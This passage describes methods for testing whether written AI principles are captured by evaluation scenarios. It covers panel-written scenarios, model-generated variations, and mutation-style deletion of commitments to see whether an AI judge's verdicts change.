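This takes the panel's time, and people tend to write about situations they know. Members who have never had a serious illness might produce two hundred scenarios about colds. A model could extend the set by changing one detail at a time, such as turning a refusal of cold medicine into a refusal of antibiotics for pneumonia. Someone on the panel would have to judge the new versions.

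The developer can also test the scenarios. In mutation testing, software engineers deliberately break a program to see whether its tests fail. Similarly, the developer would delete one commitment from the source principle, run the judge again and count the changed verdicts. If deleting "Do all this even when the choice is risky" changes no verdicts, the scenarios can't show whether the draft kept that commitment. Deleting each sub-rule in turn would show which ones the scenarios never test.

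These runs require no extra human reading, so a developer could repeat them after every edit. If deleting a commitment changes no verdicts, the scenarios may not test it, or the judge may have inferred it from the rest of the principle. Someone would have to read the judge's explanations to find out which.
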